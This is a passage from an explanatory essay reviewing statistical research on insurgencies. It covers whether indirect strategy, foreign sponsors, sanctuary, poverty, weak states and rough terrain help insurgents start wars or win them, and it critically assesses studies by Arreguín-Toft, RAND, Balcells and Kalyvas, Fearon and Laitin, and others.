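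Arreguín-Toft argues that the rule makes his test harder to pass, because it hides the earlier phases in which stronger sides failed. When he scored each phase separately, weaker sides won 23 percent of same-approach phases and 78 percent of opposite-approach ones. But giving up a strategy is itself an obvious sign that an army was losing the phase, so the phase scores aren't independent of the changes in strategy either.

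Whether a bombing campaign counts as barbarism depends partly on its outcome. A campaign that kills civilians counts as barbarism if the attacker continues after its own damage assessments cast serious doubt on whether the bombing is working. A similar campaign that was succeeding could count as a direct attack. Barbarism against a country that defends itself directly is one of the two mismatches, so some bombing campaigns are in that group because they failed.

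Two of the best-known guerrilla successes, Algeria and the Soviet war in Afghanistan, also count against the theory. The appendix lists both as same-approach wars, which the theory predicts the stronger side will win. It also lists Vietnam as a same-approach war, although a footnote in the article describes it as an opposite-approach war.

### Other differences between the wars

The comparison of win rates doesn't control for other factors. As Souva notes, governments and rebels don't choose strategies at random. Geography, technology, regime type and the leader's character all influence the choice, and any of them might also affect the outcome directly. For example, a movement can fight as guerrillas only if it has a sanctuary and popular support, and these might help it whatever the other side does.

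Arreguín-Toft did check one alternative explanation, outside support. Among weaker sides that received none, those in opposite-approach wars were still about three times as likely to win as those in same-approach wars. The book also considers whether democracies are worse at such wars, but Souva objects that a proper test would need to include the regimes on both sides. Arreguín-Toft says that the statistics can show only a correlation and that the case for causation depends on his historical studies. He adds that bribes, amnesties, power sharing or political reforms affected the result in eight wars, including the Malayan Emergency, which many writers treat as a model counterinsurgency. His theory has no category for such measures.

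### Guerrilla wars compared with other civil wars

Balcells and Kalyvas (2014), in *Does Warfare Matter?*, found that rebels do worse in guerrilla wars than in conventional civil wars. They sorted 147 civil wars from 1944 to 2004 into three types they had set out earlier: irregular (guerrilla) wars, conventional wars, of which Libya's in 2011 is a later example, and wars between two poorly armed sides, such as Liberia's. Their finding suggests that fighting indirectly may help the weak less than the theory implies.

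| | Irregular wars | Conventional civil wars |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 113 months | 40 months |
| Incumbent won | 66% | 38% |
| Draw | 22% | about 22% |
| Rebels won | 11% | about 40% |
| Battle deaths per month | 1,258 | 3,038 |

Wars between poorly armed sides lasted 49 months on average, and half of them ended in a draw. With other conditions at their average values, the chance of severe, deliberate violence against civilians was 12 percent in irregular wars, 5 percent in conventional wars and 3 percent in wars between poorly armed sides.

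The result for war length is solid. Balcells and Kalyvas found that irregular wars lasted at least twice as long as conventional ones after controlling for terrain, income, population and other conditions. The difference in length also held in a second data set of conflicts from 1946 to 2008 that killed more than 100 people in a year.

Balcells and Kalyvas describe their result on who wins as less robust than their others. In the main data, the incumbent's odds of victory in a conventional war are 0.33 times its odds in an irregular war, with an interval from 0.12 to 0.85. The rebels' odds are about 4 times as high, but the interval is wide, from 1.3 to 13. In the second data set, the incumbent's odds fall by about the same factor, while the rebels' odds are 2.5 times as high, with an interval from 0.8 to 7.6 that includes no effect. The paper's emphasis also changed before publication. The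 abstract of the 2012 working paper said that conventional wars were more likely to end in draws, while the published abstract says they are more likely to end in rebel victories.

Balcells and Kalyvas analyze outcomes using the type of war at its end, which may make guerrillas look less successful than they were. Mao advised guerrillas to wear the government down and then finish the war with a conventional offensive. A movement that did this and won would count as a conventional success. Only 12 wars changed type, but rebels won fewer than ten of the irregular wars, so even a few reclassified victories would matter. As a check, Balcells and Kalyvas also ran the analysis using the type of war at the outset.

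The 66 percent win rate for incumbents is also far above the rate in Lyall and Wilson's data, where incumbents have won about 36 percent of wars against insurgencies since the First World War. Balcells and Kalyvas took most of their outcome scores from Lyall and Wilson, so the choice of wars must explain much of the difference. Kalyvas and Balcells count a war as a civil war only if it takes place within the territory of a recognized state that is one of the main combatants. This probably excludes many wars against colonial powers and foreign occupiers, which incumbents lose more often. Guerrillas' poor record may therefore apply mainly to those fighting their own government.

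### Do long wars favor rebels?

Arreguín-Toft's mechanism depends on longer wars favoring the weaker side. Balcells and Kalyvas's estimates partly support this. With the type of war and other conditions held fixed, a war that lasts ten years longer has about a third the odds of ending in an incumbent victory and about 2.6 times the odds of ending in a draw. The odds of a rebel victory barely change, though the interval for that estimate runs from less than half the odds to more than double.

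On these figures, rebels who hold out are more likely to get a compromise, but not clearly more likely to win. Arreguín-Toft counts stalemates and unfinished wars as failures for the stronger side, so some of the successes he reports for the weaker side may be cases where it survived without winning. RAND found that governments did slightly better in longer insurgencies, which is another reason to doubt that time reliably helps rebels, although the relationship was weak.

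The extra years may not cause even the compromises. Governments defeat the weakest movements early, so the wars still going after ten years are the ones that were hard to win from the start.

### How both findings could be true

Balcells and Kalyvas suggest that guerrilla warfare makes it easier to start a rebellion and keep it going without making victory likely. They think its reputation comes from early writers such as T. E. Lawrence and from a few famous successes, including China, Cuba and Vietnam. Observers may also have assumed that rebels who fought for a long time were succeeding.

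This is compatible with a version of Arreguín-Toft's theory, because the two studies make different comparisons. He asks whether a weak side does better by avoiding the enemy's strength. Balcells and Kalyvas compare guerrillas with rebels who have tanks and artillery and are usually stronger to begin with.

Suppose a small group with rifles would have a 2 percent chance of winning in open battle and an 11 percent chance as guerrillas, while a rebel army with artillery has a 40 percent chance. Guerrilla warfare would make the small group more than five times as likely to win, yet guerrillas would still win far less often than conventional rebels. Only the 11 and 40 percent figures resemble the data. The 2 percent figure is a guess, because a group that met a modern army in the open with rifles would probably lose too quickly to appear in any list of wars.

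## How much do foreign sponsors and sanctuary help insurgents?

Guerrillas who avoid battle still need weapons, money and somewhere to rest, and a foreign state can supply all three. In modern insurgencies that one side clearly won, insurgents with a state sponsor won about two thirds of the time, compared with less than a quarter for those without one. Few other predictors look this strong. But part of this gap may exist because states sponsor groups that would have done well anyway.

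### State sponsors in 89 wars

*How Insurgencies End*, a RAND study of 89 wars, records whether the insurgents in each war had help from a foreign state, help only from others, such as emigrants abroad, or no outside help. It also records whether a state's help stopped before the war ended. The table leaves out wars that were still going on, and its last column also leaves out those that ended in compromise.

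| Outside support for insurgents | Insurgents won | Compromise | Government won | Insurgents' share of decided wars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From a state, continued | 19 | 5 | 3 | 86% |
| From a state, stopped | 2 | 7 | 8 | 20% |
| From others only | 4 | 3 | 5 | 44% |
| None | 1 | 4 | 12 | 8% |

RAND summarizes these figures as two ratios. Among decided wars, state-sponsored insurgents won two for every one they lost (67 percent), and those whose sponsors withdrew completely won one for every four they lost (20 percent). The first ratio includes the wars in which the sponsor withdrew, and without them insurgents won 86 percent.

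That higher figure probably exaggerates what support does, because a sponsor has little reason to abandon a group that is about to win. It is fairer to compare all the groups that ever had a state sponsor, which won 21 of 32 decided wars, with all those that never did, which won 5 of 22. The gap is still large, at 66 percent against 23 percent. (The text of the study gives insurgents with no outside help 3 wins in 18, which doesn't match its own table, but either record is poor.)

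In the table, insurgencies that lost their sponsor won 20 percent of decided wars, about the same as those that never had one. This suggests a milder effect than RAND describes when it says that losing a sponsor "cripples" an insurgency. However, the 20 percent figure is based on only ten decided wars, so its 95 percent interval runs from about 6 to 51 percent.

RAND also ran a regression on the 73 finished wars, scoring a government victory as 3, a compromise as 2 and an insurgent victory as 0. Only state support and the insurgents' use of terrorism had statistically significant coefficients. RAND scored continued state support as 2, no state support as 1 and withdrawn support as 0, which assumes that losing a sponsor is worse for insurgents than never having one. But the average outcome was 2.2 both where support was withdrawn and where there had been none, compared with 0.7 where it continued.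 The regression therefore confirms that insurgents with steady support did much better, as Lyall and Wilson also found, but it can't show that withdrawal does extra damage.

### Sanctuary abroad

RAND counted a foreign sanctuary as voluntary if the host government let the insurgents stay, even if it gave them nothing else. It was involuntary if the host didn't want them there but couldn't keep them out.

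| Sanctuary in another country | Insurgents won | Compromise | Government won | Insurgents' share of decided wars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | 20 | 10 | 12 | 63% |
| Involuntary | 3 | 4 | 3 | 50% |
| None | 3 | 5 | 13 | 19% |

RAND concludes that sanctuary helps insurgents win only if the host provides it willingly. Six decided wars are too few to show that involuntary sanctuary is useless, but it might help less because it often comes without other support. Of the 14 groups that had involuntary sanctuary, five had no other outside support and three had very little. A willing host often sends weapons and money too, so these may account for some of the apparent value of voluntary sanctuary. In the regression, which holds state support fixed, the coefficient for sanctuary is less than half the size of the one for state support and just misses statistical significance.

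Idean Salehyan's *Rebels Without Borders* (2009) explains why a border can protect insurgents better than distance or terrain. An army that chases them into the next country risks a second war, with that country. In North Yemen's civil war, for example, Egypt was fighting for the republican government against royalist insurgents, and its aircraft bombed villages across the border in Saudi Arabia. The Saudis had been refusing the royalists' requests for aid, but they began to pay them after the bombing.

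Salehyan found that civil wars last longer when rebels have bases in a neighboring country. The hosts tend to be states that are too weak to evict the rebels or are hostile to the government the rebels are fighting. He also argues that foreign bases make a peace deal harder to reach, because the government can't check whether rebels in another country are disarming. This evidence doesn't show whether foreign bases make rebels more likely to win.

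### Sanctuary at home

RAND says that a refuge inside the country may be as valuable as one that a foreign government willingly provides. It bases this mainly on individual cases, especially al-Qaeda in Iraq. The group shared control of Fallujah for much of 2004. After American forces retook the city, the group survived in the desert and in farmland around Ramadi. It lost those areas in 2007 and was gone from Anbar province within a year. RAND's analysts think these refuges mattered more than access to Syria, because Iraq was full of abandoned munitions and many insurgents were former soldiers who needed little training. However, tribal militias turned on the group at the same time, so it lost the tolerance of local people as well as its hiding places.

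RAND's count of all 89 wars gives little support to the idea that a safe refuge helps insurgents win. Insurgents who held territory at some point before the end won 22 of 45 decided wars (49 percent), and those who never did won 4 of 9 (44 percent). But holding territory isn't quite the same as having a safe refuge, and because 74 of the 89 groups held some, only 15 are left for comparison.

### Troops, weapons, money and bases

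RAND's table counts both a small shipment of rifles and an invading army as state support. The UCDP External Support Dataset, whose 2022 version covers 1975 to 2017, separates the types of support. It lists which foreign states helped each side in each year, and whether they provided troops, weapons, money, training or access to their territory.

Foreign troops are the form of support most clearly linked to victory. Dylan Balch-Lindsay, Andrew Enterline and Kyle Joyce, in *Third-Party Intervention and the Civil War Process* (2008), found that intervention leads to a quicker military victory for the side that receives it. Patricia Sullivan and Johannes Karreth (2015) found that military intervention for rebels generally made a rebel victory more likely, but intervention for a government helped only if the rebels could fight about as well as the government or better. A government that already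 outguns the rebels gains little from more firepower if its main problem is finding them.

Money and weapons seem to prolong wars. Katherine Sawyer, Kathleen Cunningham and William Reed (2017) used an earlier version of the Uppsala data and found that wars were less likely to end while rebels received support they could put to many uses, such as cash and arms. They argue that such support, which is harder to count than foreign troops, makes it hard for a government to judge how strong the rebels are, and therefore what offer they would accept.

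No form of support for insurgents is clearly linked to more frequent compromise. In RAND's data, compromises were most common where a state had stopped supporting the insurgents (7 of 17 finished wars) or had intervened directly for the government (8 of 17). They were less common where a state kept supporting the insurgents (5 of 27).

In North Yemen, both sides had a sponsor. Egypt sent at least 40,000 soldiers to support the republicans, while Saudi Arabia gave the royalists money and political backing but no army. Saudi support was enough to produce a stalemate within a year of the 1962 republican coup. The royalists gained a share of power in the settlement that took effect in 1970.

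The steadiness of foreign support may matter as much as its type. UNITA, an Angolan movement led by Jonas Savimbi, received help from at least a dozen governments, including China, Egypt, South Africa and the United States, but RAND found that none fully committed itself. China trained Savimbi and a handful of others in the 1960s and sent a few weapons. When South Africa invaded in 1975 to support UNITA and an ally, the Soviet Union responded by sending tanks, rockets and aircraft to the rival MPLA, which had taken over the government, and Cuba sent thousands of troops. UNITA fought on for decades and never took power. RAND suggests that full Chinese backing in 1966 might have changed this, but this can't be tested. It is clearer that aid to insurgents has to be judged against the aid their opponents receive.

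### Do foreign allies help governments?

In the 89 wars RAND studied, governments with foreign help did slightly worse than those without it. Governments won 4 of the 9 decided wars in which a foreign state sent them ground troops or aircraft, 2 of the 6 in which it sent only money or advisers, and 22 of the 39 in which it did neither. RAND concludes that governments are better off without support, partly because it tends to make them dependent.

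A simpler explanation is that governments ask for help when they are losing. Stephen Gent (2008) argued that this hides the benefit of intervention, since foreign armies tend to aid governments that face unusually strong rebels. If so, it would suggest the help worked if governments that received it won as often as those that didn't.

In The Strategist's *Paths to victory in the Australian defence and security context* (2013), Christopher Paul reports results from RAND's later study, *Paths to Victory* (2013), on which he was lead author. Governments won 14 of the 28 wars in which foreign forces fought for them, about the same rate as other governments, so the study doesn't confirm that foreign help does harm. Large foreign ground forces did no better than small contingents of advisers, special forces and aircraft. The one exception was wars in which a foreign state's regular ground troops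 fought for the insurgents, which no government won without foreign ground troops on its side too.

Governments can also suffer when an ally withdraws. The United States had more than 530,000 troops in Vietnam in 1968 and about 35,000 by 1972, and it halved its funding between 1973 and 1974. By late 1974, a lack of fuel and parts had grounded a fifth of South Vietnam's air force, and the government fell the following year. RAND considers the loss of American funds a significant cause of the collapse, but doubts that the government would have lasted more than a few years even with the money. In Afghanistan, by contrast, Soviet money and arms kept the communist government in power for more than two years after the Soviet army left.

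### Cutting off what insurgents need

*Paths to Victory*, by Paul and three colleagues, looks at supplies from the government's side. It covers 71 insurgencies that ended between 1944 and 2010 and uses qualitative comparative analysis, a method for finding combinations of conditions rather than estimating the average effect of each.

Researchers mark every condition as present or absent in each war, group the wars that share the same combination, and check who won. If two combinations lead to the same result and differ in only one condition, they drop that condition. Suppose governments won whenever they cut off the insurgents' supplies and had motivated soldiers, whether or not they had foreign troops. The researchers would drop foreign troops from the pattern for victory and keep the other two conditions. They repeat this until they can't simplify the combinations further.

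*Qualitative Comparative Analysis of 30 Insurgencies, 1978-2008* (Paul, Clarke and Grill 2012) had already used the method to test 20 approaches to counterinsurgency. The larger study tested 24. According to *Paths to victory*, Paul's article summarizing the work, the team first set aside 12 of the 71 wars because they thought the end of colonialism or apartheid had decided them, rather than anything the army did. In the remaining 59, the evidence strongly supported 17 of the 24 approaches.

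Three conditions were present in every government victory, and all three never occurred together in a war that the insurgents won:

- The government's forces were flexible and able to adapt.
- The government and its own security forces were committed and motivated.
- The government managed to reduce the insurgents' tangible support.

Tangible support means the insurgents' ability to get fighters, money, equipment, intelligence and sanctuary, whatever the source. It differs from popular support because people may sympathize with a movement without giving it anything, or supply it out of fear. RAND's *Keys to Successful Counterinsurgency Campaigns Explored* (2010), which summarizes the earlier 30-case study, rates tangible support as more important than popular support. Paul and Clarke's *Evidence of Effective Approaches to Counterinsurgency, 1978-2008* calls the ability to interrupt tangible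 support the best single predictor of a government's success.

This is weaker evidence than it seems, because cutting off insurgents' supplies is almost part of the definition of winning. An insurgency that can no longer find recruits, money or weapons has nearly lost already, whatever the cause. The analysts also knew who had won when they judged whether a government had reduced support. And tangible support includes what insurgents get from local people, so the finding doesn't show how much foreign sponsors matter.

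The perfect pattern also leaves room for exceptions. If a condition were present in all of 30 government victories, it could still plausibly be missing from up to about 10 percent of future ones. The true margin is probably wider, because the team chose these three conditions from a long list after seeing how well each fitted the same wars.

### Do sponsors back likely winners?

Suppose there are 50 strong rebel groups, which win 70 percent of their wars, and 50 weak ones, which win 20 percent. Sponsors can tell them apart and back 40 of the strong groups and 10 of the weak ones. Suppose also that their support has no effect.

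| | Strong groups | Weak groups | Total wins | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supported | 28 wins from 40 | 2 wins from 10 | 30 of 50 | 60% |
| Unsupported | 7 wins from 10 | 8 wins from 40 | 15 of 50 | 30% |

Supported groups could win twice as often even if the support did nothing for them. This selection effect makes figures like RAND's 66 and 23 percent hard to interpret.

Many researchers try to correct for this by including a measure of rebel strength in the regression, but sponsors may know more about a group's strength than researchers do. Suppose the researchers' measure is right for 80 percent of groups. Among the groups they label strong, the supported ones would win 67 percent of the time and the unsupported ones 45 percent. Among those they label weak, the figures would be 45 and 23 percent. The false gap would shrink from 30 points to 22, so a fairly good measure of strength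 would remove only about a quarter of it.

But real sponsors may not choose this way. Salehyan, Kristian Skrede Gleditsch and David Cunningham (2011), in *Explaining External Support for Insurgent Groups*, found that moderately strong groups were the most likely to get foreign support. The weakest groups offer a sponsor little prospect of success, while the strongest need help less and may not want the conditions that come with it. If sponsors pass over the strongest groups, a simple comparison of groups with and without support could even understate its effect. RAND notes that a state may also back insurgents only to cause trouble for a rival, and drop them once that stops being useful.

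### When support ends for outside reasons

A better test would use cases where a sponsor left for reasons unrelated to how the war was going. If the insurgents then collapsed, their earlier success is harder to attribute to their own strength.

Greece comes close. Communist insurgents there used Yugoslavia as their main sanctuary and supply route from 1945. When government troops drove them out of their mountain bases, they crossed the border, regrouped and returned. After Yugoslavia broke with the Soviet Union, the Greek communists stayed loyal to Moscow, and in July 1949 Yugoslavia's leader, Tito, closed the border to them. The war was over by the end of the year.

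Tito's reason for closing the border had little to do with the fighting in Greece, but two other things had also changed. The insurgents, with about 20,000 troops, had begun to hold ground and fight as regular infantry. The army had grown to nearly 200,000 under a better commander and had the insurgents on the defensive before the border closed. RAND considers the loss of Yugoslavia essential to the insurgents' collapse, but that loss may equally have hastened a defeat that was already likely.

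The Kurdish rebellion in Iraq also collapsed soon after Iran abandoned it in 1975. This is a less clean test, because Iraq made concessions in a border dispute to get Iran to stop. Thailand persuaded Malaysia to deny sanctuary to Thailand's Malay Muslim insurgents. Within a few years, the groups involved had ceased to be a serious force, but the grievances behind them remained, and the insurgency revived around 2001 as a loose movement of independent cells.

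Many insurgents lost their sponsors at once when the Cold War ended, for reasons that had little to do with any one insurgency. Kalyvas and Balcells found that guerrilla wars became a much smaller share of new civil wars after 1991, which fits the idea that superpower support had sustained them. But governments lost their patrons in the same years, so a change in who won after 1991 wouldn't isolate the effect of insurgents losing theirs.

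In its questionnaire, RAND asked analysts whether state support had ended and whether this had doomed the insurgency, but not why the sponsor left. The 17 finished wars in which a sponsor withdrew may therefore include some in which the insurgency was already doomed when the sponsor left. Sorting these wars by the sponsor's reason for leaving would test the effect of withdrawal better than the 1 to 4 ratio does, though each group would contain only a few wars.

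## Do rough terrain and weak states help insurgents win?

Insurgents without a foreign host need a place at home where soldiers and police seldom go. Mountains, forests or a government too weak to run its own countryside may give them one. State capacity is a government's ability to tax, police and administer its territory. Poverty, which many researchers treat as a sign of low state capacity, is one of the best predictors of where insurgencies begin. Rough terrain is a weaker predictor. There is little evidence that either poverty or rough terrain makes insurgents more likely to win.

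### Why insurgencies start where the state is weak

Fearon and Laitin begin with the fact that insurgents are much weaker than the government, at least at first. Many wars that killed thousands of civilians involved only a few hundred or a few thousand active rebels. Even a poor country's army could destroy a group that size if it could find it, so the rebels need the people around them not to reveal where they are.

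Popular sympathy helps, but Fearon and Laitin don't think rebels need it. Rebels who know what everyone in a village is doing can threaten anyone who informs on them. The threat works less well in cities, where people can inform anonymously, and in rural areas where the government has competent police and officials. Weak governments may help the rebels recruit. Some can't control their field commanders, and others let soldiers loot instead of paying them properly, which tends to keep insurgencies going.

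Grievances are too common to explain why only some countries have insurgencies. Fearon and Laitin accept that grievances motivate many rebels, but 500 to 2,000 guerrillas can sustain a long and destructive war, and nearly every country has that many angry people.

### What the country data show

Fearon and Laitin tested this argument on 161 countries between 1945 and 1999, recording for each country and year whether a civil war began. Their main analysis excludes 13 wars against colonial rule because comparable data on whole empires are scarce. The table shows the estimated chance that a civil war would start within ten years in an otherwise typical country. The low and high values are the 10th and 90th percentiles, and incomes are in 1985 dollars.

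| Condition | Chance at the low value | Chance at the high value |
|---|---|---|
| Income per person | 18% ($573) | 1% ($9,505) |
| Mountainous share of the country | 6.5% (none) | 13.2% (about half) |
| Population | 6.4% (1.4 million) | 16.4% (56.3 million) |

Income makes by far the largest difference. Ethnic diversity, democracy and government discrimination against minority languages or religions did not predict civil war once Fearon and Laitin held income fixed. Income inequality didn't either, but they had poor data on it and claim only that it has no powerful effect.

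Rich and poor countries differ in many lasting ways, so Fearon and Laitin also compared each country with itself over time. Halving a country's income raised its odds of civil war by about 70 percent, the same as in the comparison across countries. This estimate uses the logarithm of income, which treats a fall from $8,000 to $4,000 the same as a fall from $800 to $400. When they used income in plain dollars, the result was too uncertain to rule out chance.

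Civil wars kept breaking out about as often as before between 1950 and 1999, even though the median country's income roughly doubled, which should have cut its odds of civil war by about 35 percent. Fearon and Laitin guess that this happened because small arms became easier to get or knowledge of guerrilla methods spread. If so, potential rebels grew stronger along with governments, and a given level of state capacity offered less protection than it once had.

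### Weak states or cheap recruits?

Collier and Hoeffler (2004), in *Greed and grievance in civil war*, found a similar link with income but explained it differently. They used data on 79 civil wars between 1960 and 1999 to predict whether a war would start in each five-year period. They estimated that halving a country's income nearly doubles the odds of a war starting, with a 95 percent interval of about 1.4 to 2.7 times.

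"Greed and Grievance in Civil War" argues that poverty makes rebels cheap to recruit, because poor people give up less income when they join. Its example is the Russian civil war, in which the Red and White armies had four million desertions between them. Most of the soldiers were peasants, and they deserted ten times as often in summer as in winter because they had more to gain at home during the harvest.

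Collier and Hoeffler also used the share of boys in secondary school and recent economic growth to measure what recruits give up. In their model, an average country has an 11.5 percent risk of civil war over five years. Raising secondary enrollment by ten percentage points lowers this risk to 8.6 percent, and an extra percentage point of annual growth lowers it to 10.4 percent.

Data on schooling can't settle the dispute because schooling is so closely correlated with income that Collier and Hoeffler couldn't include both in the same regression. In Fearon and Laitin's regressions, neither schooling nor the proportion of young men in the population predicted anything beyond what income already did.

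Growth is a better test, since jobs can disappear in a few years while police forces and tax offices usually change slowly. But a slump also cuts the government's revenue, and the growth estimate is fairly fragile. The estimate shrank by more than a third, and could have been due to chance, when Collier and Hoeffler counted wars less than a year apart as a single war.

Fearon and Laitin agree that poverty may make recruiting easier, but they think most of the effect comes from weak government. Their best evidence is that a country's odds of civil war are about five times higher in its first two years of independence, when it has just lost the backing of the imperial army. Poverty is unlikely to explain this increase because incomes don't suddenly fall at independence, but people may have new reasons to fight over who will govern.

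Until about 1990, France gave military support to the rulers of its former colonies south of the Sahara. Three civil wars broke out in those 16 countries during that period, compared with 17 in the region's other 25 countries. Holding other conditions fixed, the odds of war were nearly two thirds lower under French protection, though the difference isn't quite large enough to rule out chance. Former French colonies in general were no more peaceful than other countries, which suggests that French troops mattered more than French law or administration.

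The recruitment argument is also incomplete, because low wages make soldiers cheap for the government as well as for the rebels. Low wages would favor the rebels only if rebels depended more on cheap labor than the army did, or if the government couldn't make good use of its recruits.

Holtermann (2012), in *Explaining the Development–Civil War Relationship*, also considers state weakness the stronger explanation. He argues that rebels can take control of remote settlements the government rarely reaches, then recruit there through persuasion, threats and pay. On this view, poverty may make recruiting easier, but rebels first need access to people the police can't reach. This seems the most plausible reading of the evidence, though income data alone can't prove it.

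### Measuring state capacity directly

Researchers could avoid some of this argument by measuring state capacity directly, but they disagree about what to measure. *Measuring state capacity* (Hendrix 2010) reviews three approaches, which focus on military strength, on bureaucracy and administration, and on the quality and coherence of political institutions.

Each measure of state capacity has problems. Military strength is easy to count in soldiers or spending, but a government that expects a revolt will probably enlarge its army, so armies may be largest where the risk is highest. To measure bureaucracy, researchers often survey experts about how competent and honest a country's officials are. These surveys come closer to measuring what matters in a village, but the experts may mark a country down because they have heard about its violence. Tax collection is a more objective measure, and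 it reflects state capacity because a government needs records, offices and some public cooperation to collect taxes. Governments that live on oil revenue, however, can look rich without developing any of these. After comparing 15 measures, Hendrix recommended surveys of bureaucratic quality and measures of tax capacity.

Using one measure of political institutions, Fearon and Laitin found that governments mixing democratic and autocratic features had about 68 percent higher odds of civil war than full autocracies. They suspect that such governments are often too divided or short of resources to crush a new rebel group. But they warn that low-level fighting may itself lead the people who score regimes to put a country in the mixed category. They had also followed the scorers' advice to put a country in that category for years when its central authority had collapsed. When they instead filled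 in those years from the scores before and after, the difference in odds was no longer quite statistically significant.

*State Capacity as a Conceptual Variable* (2010), an essay on security research, makes this criticism more broadly. It argues that many explanations attributing violence to low state capacity are circular. If researchers call a state weak because rebels control part of it, they have only redescribed the rebellion. To avoid this, they have to measure capacity before the fighting starts, and by something other than the absence of fighting.

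Even good measures may not show which part of state capacity matters most. Hanson and Sigman, in *Leviathan's Latent Dimensions*, divide it into the ability to raise revenue, use force and administer. They expect each to support the others, since a government needs money to pay its police and may need police to collect taxes. They infer capacity statistically from many indicators at once, which reduces the effect of errors in any single one. But if revenue, force and administration improve together, it is hard to tell from a regression which of them prevents war.

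### Do mountains and forests matter?

Collier and Hoeffler appear to contradict Fearon and Laitin about mountains. They found no statistically significant link between mountains and the start of war when they controlled for other conditions, and they dropped mountains from their final model. Without those controls, countries where a war was about to start were more mountainous, with mountains covering 25 percent of their land on average, compared with 15 percent in countries that stayed at peace.

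The two estimates are about the same size. In the last of Collier and Hoeffler's models to include mountains, a country that is half mountainous has about twice the odds of civil war of one with no mountains. Fearon and Laitin's figures also imply roughly a doubling. Collier and Hoeffler's interval is much wider, running from slightly lower odds to about five times higher, partly because missing data left them with only 46 of their 79 wars. Their result is therefore not evidence that mountains have no effect.

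However, the two teams used the same index of mountainous land, so any flaw in it affects both teams' results. The physical geographer John Gerrard made the index for the World Bank. Fearon and Laitin estimated values for 21 countries missing from it, using the difference between each country's highest and lowest points. They also note that the index leaves out swamps and jungle, and doesn't account for whether people live in the mountains or can find food there.

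The evidence that terrain matters is weaker for forests. Forests covered 28 percent of the land where wars were about to start and 31 percent elsewhere, and Collier and Hoeffler found no significant effect on whether wars started. But their measure treats all forest alike. Finland is mostly forest but has good roads and police throughout, so its example tells us little about whether a forest that the police can't easily enter shelters insurgents.

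Bleaney and Dimico found in *Incidence, Onset and Duration of Civil Wars* that poverty and mountains predicted the incidence of civil war under each set of coding rules they tried. Incidence means whether a country is at war in a given year, so it combines how often wars start with how long they last. If two countries each have one civil war in 50 years, but one war lasts two years and the other ten, the second country has five times the incidence. Bleaney and Dimico think mountains make rebellions harder to defeat, which would increase incidence even if mountains never caused a war.

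### Why the location of the fighting matters

A national average of terrain ruggedness is a poor measure of the ground on which insurgents fight. Sri Lanka's mountains are in the center of the island, for example, but the Tamil Tigers fought mostly in the flatter north and east. A study that uses the country's average would treat the Tigers as if they had used the mountains, and it might miss the jungle where they operated. Elsewhere, a small rugged region might shelter an insurgency in a mostly flat country.

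Distance from the government may matter more than the shape of the land. In *Geography, Rebel Capability, and the Duration of Civil Conflict*, Halvard Buhaug, Scott Gates and Päivi Lujala (2009) used the location of each conflict zone instead of the country's average geography, and found that conflicts lasted longer when they were far from the capital or along a remote border. Distance makes it harder for an army to supply its soldiers and for officials to keep in touch with villages. Remote borders may also help insurgents by giving them refuge on the other side.

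Collier and Hoeffler tried to measure remoteness by how evenly each country's people were spread across its territory. In their model, an otherwise average country with a perfectly even spread would have a 37 percent risk of civil war over five years, compared with 11.5 percent for the average country. This result is less certain than those figures imply, because the raw data had the opposite pattern, with people slightly more concentrated in countries where wars were about to start. The estimate also lost statistical significance when they used income in place of schooling.

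*Beyond Elevation*, a conference paper on the geography of civil war, compares ethnic groups instead of countries. It combines several kinds of terrain with land use and more realistic distances between the center and the periphery to predict which groups will become involved in civil war. Land use matters because insurgents need food. They can buy or take it near farms, but they are more likely to be seen there than on a bare mountain.

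Places within one country also share a national government, so a weak capital can't explain the differences between them. Fighting still tends to break out in a country's poorer areas, but those often have the fewest police, so local income doesn't settle the dispute about recruits either. Maps of violence can also understate the importance of rough terrain. Insurgents may rest in the hills and attack on the roads below, so most of the recorded violence would be on easy ground even if the hills were essential.

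### Separating rough ground from weak government

Rough terrain can help cause weak government. Roads through mountains are expensive to build, so officials visit less often, taxes are harder to collect and farmers get less for their crops. Fearon and Laitin point out that the relationship also works the other way, because richer states build roads that open up difficult land. A poor mountainous district may therefore have an insurgency because of its mountains, its poverty or its absent officials, and it is hard to tell which because the three usually occur together.

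Holding income fixed in a regression can't fully solve this. If mountains cause war partly by keeping people poor, holding income fixed removes that part of their effect and leaves only the difference between countries that are equally poor but unequally mountainous. In Fearon and Laitin's main model, which includes both income and mountains, each still predicts civil war, which suggests that mountains aren't just a proxy for poverty. The mountain estimate is less dependable than the income estimate, though. It shrinks by nearly half when they consider only ethnic wars, and is then too uncertain to rule out no effect.

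Fearon and Laitin also draw on the history of the European colonial empires. The empires had the same mountains and ethnic divisions before the Second World War as after it, yet they faced fairly little active rebellion until the war weakened the countries that ran them. The weakening of those states could explain the change better than terrain, but the new United Nations system had also given independence movements international support.

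In *Places to hide*, Carter, Shaver and Wright (2019) propose another way terrain could lead to war. They argue that rugged land kept communities apart and made them harder for states to repress, so more distinct ethnic groups survived there. Governments were then more likely to exclude these groups from political power. Using maps of terrain, ethnic groups and civil wars, they estimate that up to 40 percent of rugged terrain's effect on civil war comes from this exclusion.

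Fearon and Laitin estimate that the ten-year risk of civil war is 6.7 percentage points higher in a half-mountainous country than in a flat one. As a rough illustration, if the 40 percent figure applied to that gap, exclusion would account for up to 2.7 points and other causes, such as better hiding places, for at least 4. This split is reliable only if no unmeasured condition leads to both exclusion and war. A weak government might lead to both, for instance, if it kept power by favoring one group and policed the countryside badly.

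The finding also qualifies Fearon and Laitin's view of grievances. They found that ethnic diversity didn't predict civil war, but a country can be diverse without excluding anyone from power. Some of the apparent military value of mountains may result from how governments treated the people who live there.

### Do these advantages lead to victory?

Hills and weak policing may help insurgents survive in a remote district, but to take power they must still defeat the government in the capital and other large cities. Insurgents who want independence for a remote region have an easier task, but they still have to make the government give it up.

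Fearon and Laitin's count of civil wars fits this distinction. About 2.3 wars started each year between 1945 and 1999, but only about 1.85 ended. Unfinished wars built up, so their average age rose from two years in 1947 to about 15 in 1999. In many of these wars, evidently neither side could defeat the other.

The most direct evidence on terrain and victory is Lyall and Wilson's finding that the elevation of the conflict zone made no detectable difference to who won. They measured elevation where the fighting took place, unlike studies that use national averages, but elevation is a poor guide to ruggedness. Collier and Hoeffler rejected altitude as a measure because it confuses high plateaus with mountains and misses rugged hills at lower heights. An army can drive across a high plateau much more easily than through steep, low hills. The finding is therefore good evidence that height alone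 doesn't help insurgents win, but weaker evidence about ruggedness.

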